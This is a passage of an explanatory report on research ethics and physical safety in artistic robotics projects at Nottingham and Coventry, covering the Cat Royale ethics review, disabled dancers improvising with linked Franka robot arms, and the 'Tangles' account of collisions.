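Benford and his co-authors mostly agree with Munteanu. In their experience, the committees never tried to shut the project down, and discussing reputation alerted them to risks they had underestimated. Junior colleagues might have faced online abuse, and an injured cat might have caused an outcry that made it harder for the university's vets to do their research. They admit they could also have looked like "research tourists" who borrow another field's methods and leave the damage behind. They also cite Deborah Martin and Joshua Inwood's warning that direct talks with a board can be unequal, especially for students and junior staff, though their own team was led by an established professor and was well placed to argue its case.

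The review gave the public some reason for confidence. The first committee was prepared to refuse, the third examined the welfare arrangements in detail, and the agreed wording protected readers from a misleading scientific claim as well as protecting the university. This is reason to believe that the cats were well cared for during the twelve days, but none of the committees certified the robot for use without its staff. Drury and colleagues record that when people worried the robot might injure a cat, the team answered that it was "not that kind of robot" because a human always controlled it.

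All three committees also belonged to a university that stood to gain from the project's success. The RSPCA, the animal welfare charity, was a more independent check, but accounts of its role differ. According to Blast Theory's website, senior RSPCA staff supervised throughout the twelve days, while Benford and colleagues mention only its guidance on the enclosure, the games and the welfare procedures.

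The application to the committees gave practical reasons for using cats but left out the artistic one, which was that their mixture of cuteness and independence might make the audience uncomfortable. The team thought this was outside the committees' scope, or perhaps feared confusing matters further. Looking back, they suspect that the same discomfort influenced the committees' reactions, and suggest that reviewers from the arts and humanities might have raised it openly.

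The authors deserve credit for publishing this, along with the objections to their first application. But they are describing the review of their own project, and they may need the same committees' approval again. Committee members saw drafts of the paper, but it contains no separate account from them. The authors end by questioning whether writing the paper was ethical, since they had not planned it when they applied and never discussed the possibility with the committees during the review.

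## Somatic safety: learning about a robot through physical contact

Touch was the purpose of Embodied Trust in TAS: Robots, Dance, Different Bodies, whereas the robot arm in Cat Royale never needed to touch a cat. Professional dancers with disabilities gripped industrial robot arms, brushed against them and ducked under them as they moved, and researchers studied what the dancers learned about the machines from this contact.

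Sarah Whatley, a dance researcher at Coventry University, led the project, with Benford and the Nottingham roboticist Praminda Caleb-Solly as co-investigators. Coventry received £103,367, just under half of the hub's grant, according to the university. The other partner was Candoco, a company of disabled and non-disabled dancers. The project aimed to reimagine contact with robots, which engineers usually treat as a hazard, as "creative, expressive and trustworthy". Several of the team had already worked together on covers for prosthetic limbs. Somabotics' *Dancing with Robots* describes that earlier project, in which an algorithm turned disabled dancers' recorded movements into shapes for 3D printing.

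The team combined contact improvisation with soma design. In contact improvisation, dancers make up a dance by leaning on, lifting and catching one another, and learn to recover from accidents by staying aware of the other person's body. Soma design, which Kristina Höök of KTH in Stockholm developed, asks designers to start from bodily sensation, feeling and movement. In one such exercise, researchers slapped their own arms and noticed how long the sting lasted.

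The researchers took part in the early exercises themselves. During one, Benford saw someone about to bump into his partner, who was dancing with closed eyes, and put himself between them. Afterwards he could not say why he had decided that the two should not touch. *Friction in Processual Ethics* (Garrett, Brundell and colleagues, 2025), which Benford co-wrote, uses the incident to show that people act on habits about acceptable contact before thinking about them.

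### Two linked arms

*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes five three-day workshops, and gives the duration of the work as 18 months in one place and 15 in another. Garrett and colleagues date the workshops from July 2023 to April 2024 and say the first lasted only a day. The 15- and 18-month figures may include preparation and analysis. The team had four professional dancers, but the study follows two, whom Garrett and colleagues name as Kat Hawkins and Welly O'Brien.

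After trying several robots, including the four-legged Spot, the dancers chose a Franka arm for the quality of its movement. The team linked two of these arms. One dancer, the "Manipulator", pressed buttons at the end of the first arm that let them move it by hand. Software sent the first arm's joint positions to the second arm, which copied the movement and became a partner for the other dancer, the "Responder". The software could also record a movement and replay it on either arm.

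The safety briefing went badly. The roboticists warned of anything they could not rule out, such as a malfunction. The dancers wanted to know what to avoid, as they would ask a new partner about a sore shoulder or weak knee. The dancers could only conclude that everything was unsafe, and each attempt to clarify made the arms sound more dangerous. One designer suggested that a person could play the robot, but a member of the dance team objected that this felt like "blindfolding an able-bodied person".

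A team leader ended the deadlock by giving everyone a job. Two people each held an emergency stop button, one roboticist looked after the arms and another watched the computer. Kate Marsh, a dancer and researcher at Coventry, decided when each dance began and ended. The rest were the audience and were allowed to speak up if something looked wrong.

The team filmed 45 improvisations, about 75 minutes of dancing, along with practice and discussion. They took 60 extracts from the video, chose 13 together for closer study, and published the three that best illustrated their themes. Because the three were chosen for this purpose, they cannot show how often the dancers were at risk. Benford and colleagues say only that the overwhelming majority of interactions passed without incident.

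### The arm that froze

On 6 December 2023, the Manipulator moved the first arm in wide curves above her head, watching her partner and steering by touch. She sped up, pushing the arm back and forth in waves, and was visibly enjoying herself when it locked. The arm had exceeded one of the manufacturer's limits on position, speed, acceleration and turning force, which apply when a person guides it by hand.

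The dancers often encountered this "freeze". They asked the roboticist about it and wiggled the arm to find the point at which it would lock, as they might test a human partner. Neither approach worked well because the arm stopped so suddenly, and they eventually had to move it more slowly.

Benford and colleagues propose that a robot's resistance should increase gradually as it nears a limit, so that a person can feel the limit coming. They would also like robots to have handles, finger holds or tethers. The dancers controlled the arm better when they gripped it in other places as well as at the buttons, but its smooth surface did not show which parts were safe to hold and which joints might trap a hand.

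Both ideas are plausible, but the team tested neither. The team acknowledges that handles might make an arm collide with itself. Gradual resistance could also encourage people to work close to the limit, whereas a sudden stop had taught these dancers to keep well away from it.

### Turning away from a moving arm

Two months later the dancers had swapped roles and grown bolder. O'Brien steered with her eyes closed, to ominous music, while Hawkins moved beside the second arm. Hawkins turned away from it, rested a forearm on it and crouched underneath. When it swung down, Hawkins dropped to the floor and out of its reach. The paper records a slight collision with Hawkins's back, though Hawkins remembered the downward movement more than any pressure. Hawkins said it was like a clear lead from a human partner: "okay, you want me to go there".

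Rachael Garrett of KTH was holding the stop button for that arm. She almost pressed it but held back because she believed Hawkins was taking the risk deliberately, and she did not want to overrule a professional. When the team reviewed the video, they decided she had been right to hold back, but for a different reason. Stopping the arm there could have trapped Hawkins on the floor or caused a collision when Hawkins tried to get up.

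The team's reason is much better, but Garrett does not mention it in her account of what she was thinking at the time. Respect for Hawkins's skill would have been a poor guide if Hawkins had misjudged the arm. Benford and colleagues conclude that whoever holds the button must be able to tell a risk that is part of the performance from one the dancer has not noticed, which requires knowing both the dancer and the robot well. The episode also shows that an emergency stop can itself be dangerous, so the person holding the button needs to know what position the arm will be left in.

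### The wrong recording

On the same day, a dancer was leaning back on some cushions, prostheses off, while the team tested a recorded movement, mistakenly playing one robot arm's recording on the other. The arms were the same model, but one stood in an open space where it could swing low, and the other beside raised seating.

Twelve seconds into the published video, the button holder was watching the end of the robot arm move, and the man at the computer had looked up. At 20 seconds the dancer drew in both arms and glanced at the button holder, while the man made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. The robot arm then changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's legs. At 29 seconds, when it was close to the dancer's left thigh, the button holder cut the power.

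She was not sure that she had pressed the button properly. The dancer pointed out that someone sitting back and watching has not chosen to take a risk, and admitted not having known "what it felt like to be hit by a robot". The cushions the team had added for safety may have made it harder to escape.

The paper therefore recommends practising with the stop button until it feels familiar, and letting people experience being hit by a robot within safe limits. It also suggests that future robots might respond to signs of unease such as a glance or a change of posture.

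Any laboratory could easily start practising with the button now, but teaching a robot to recognise unease is far harder. The researchers hope to avoid invasive monitoring, but a robot that looks for drawn-in arms is still monitoring people. They also criticise existing social robots for relying on a narrow and "normative" range of gestures, which would be an especially serious problem for people whose bodies move differently. A simpler remedy was to rely on the audience, who already had permission to speak up. If anyone had called out when the dancer's arms moved, the button holder might have had several more seconds to react.

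### What somatic safety adds

Benford and colleagues use these episodes to develop the idea of somatic safety, in which people learn and enact safety through the body as well as reasoning about it. They see the body as both capable and vulnerable, and safety as something a person and a robot keep negotiating through contact.

They contrast this with "safety in the mind", meaning the rules, risk assessments and software that people prepare before they go near a robot. Factories put robots in cages, or use sensors that slow a machine when someone comes too close. Other systems predict where a person will move and plan a path around them. The paper accepts that such methods make sense for factories and vehicles, but expects them to fall short where a robot has to touch people, as in therapy or personal care.

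The contrast is a little too sharp. One of the cited safety models, by Malik and Bilberg, already includes guiding a robot by hand and limiting its force, both of which are meant for robots that people will touch. The more original claim is about how people come to know a robot. A dancer can learn from a briefing that the arm has a speed limit, but the dancers still had to handle the arm to learn how fast they could move it.

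The dancers' disabilities were relevant to this claim because people who dance with a prosthesis or wheelchair already know a lot about moving with a machine. The team tried not to be overprotective and treated the dancers as skilled professionals learning to use new equipment. When some designers asked whether they were doing enough to empower them, members of the dance team questioned the assumption that disabled people lack power.

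### Feeling safe and being safe

The paper names care and rehabilitation as places where somatic safety will be needed, but a study of two expert dancers provides little evidence about how it would work there. Dancers learn how to fall and absorb a collision, whereas a patient recovering from a stroke may be unable to drop to one knee when a robot arm comes down.

A person can also feel at ease with a dangerous machine, as the dancer on the cushions did shortly before the near miss. In the hub's terms, physical familiarity can make a robot more trusted without making it more trustworthy. Practice may correct misplaced confidence as well as needless fear, but only if the robot's behaviour stays much the same. In this case, the same model of arm became dangerous because someone had loaded the wrong file.

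The results are also difficult to apply to autonomous systems because O'Brien was moving the arm when Hawkins felt a clear lead from it. O'Brien's eyes were closed, so she could not adjust to Hawkins, but the movement was still a dancer's. The successful dance is therefore better evidence that people can read each other through a machine than that they can read a machine acting on its own. No human was guiding the arm in the episode with the wrong recording, which ended in an emergency stop, but one mishap proves little about replayed movement.

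Garrett and colleagues answer most such worries by saying that somatic safety should "augment, rather than replace" other methods. They followed this principle themselves, holding briefings, assigning roles and keeping people at the stop buttons throughout. A roboticist also kept a third stop button secret so that the two official button holders would not become complacent. Garrett and colleagues learned of it only towards the end of the project. The third button made the dances safer than almost anyone in the room knew, but it also meant that the dancers had agreed to arrangements they did not fully understand. With so much protection in place, the study cannot show how much of the safety came from the dancers' skill.

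### Collisions as long events

*Tangles*, of which Benford is first author, extends the argument from touch to collision. It grew out of a two-day soma design workshop in which researchers bumped into telepresence robots, walking aids and Spot. They had to switch off Spot's collision avoidance to stage a real collision. They also gave Spot a flexible tail with a tennis ball on the end, which worked much as the toys did in Cat Royale.

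The researchers concluded that a collision starts well before contact and continues afterwards. They divide it into nine stages: consent, preparation, launch, contact, ripple, sting, untangling, debris and reflection. Launch is the point after which nobody can safely call the collision off. The stages may overlap or be missing, and other people may become involved, so the researchers call the event a "tangle". They apply the idea to Clover's struggle with the robot arm in Cat Royale and to an accident with a small drone.

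Before the accident, the pilot had turned the drone to face a colleague. When the pilot tried to pull it back, it flew forwards, hit the colleague's chin and caught in her hair. The colleague had seen it coming but did not move, because she thought the pilot had control and that she would look silly if she showed fear. An account of only the first impact would leave out this misplaced trust and the propellers' repeated strikes afterwards.

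*Tangles* borrows a phrase from research on children's play when it recommends keeping people "as safe as necessary" instead of "as safe as possible". The phrase does not specify who decides what is necessary. The paper says that collisions are not always desirable and that people must be able to withdraw consent, but the woman with the drone in her hair had never agreed to be hit. Its nine stages are most useful for working out what happened in a collision. Its design ideas are more speculative, particularly for walking aids, because none of the researchers in that group was an older adult with a mobility impairment. The dance project avoided this weakness by putting disabled dancers in charge of the creative work.

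### Somabotics and Different Bodies

In October 2024 Benford won a £6 million Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship (University of Nottingham, *World-leading researcher named as Turing fellow*, 2024). He was one of three new fellows sharing £15 million (UKRI, *World-leading researchers named as Turing AI fellows*). His five-year programme, Somabotics, combines artist-led research with soma design. Its planned works include robots that embrace and groom people, and robots that dance and play music with them. Benford said in the Nottingham announcement that he wanted the public to reflect on AI's future role in society, "especially on how it might become more inclusive".

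The dance research continues within Somabotics as Different Bodies, which Garrett leads. At a workshop in September 2025, the team discussed costumes for the robots and ways to extend the arms so they could touch the dancers. The team decided to make a film and a live performance that might tour, according to Somabotics' *Different Bodies Dancing with Robots Workshop* (2025). In February 2026 they worked on a stage for three dancers and two robots, and Somabotics' *Timeline* lists filming at a hangar in Bedford that July.

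The team has continued to write about touch. In *Touch, agency and the interplay between dance, disability and robotics*, Whatley, Marsh and colleagues (2026) suggest that questions of consent may carry different weight when a disabled dancer's partner is a robot. In their 2026 conference poster *Dance, disability and robots*, Benford, Marsh and Whatley say that movement-tracking systems should not smooth over the differences between bodies.

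That concern will matter more if software starts to compose the robots' movements. According to Somabotics' *Different Bodies*, the team planned to hear in April 2026 from Kieran Woodward, a Somabotics researcher who uses AI models to generate robot dance. Dancing with an arm whose movements were generated by AI would be a harder test of somatic safety than the 2024 improvisation, because the dancer would have to interpret a lead that did not come from another dancer.
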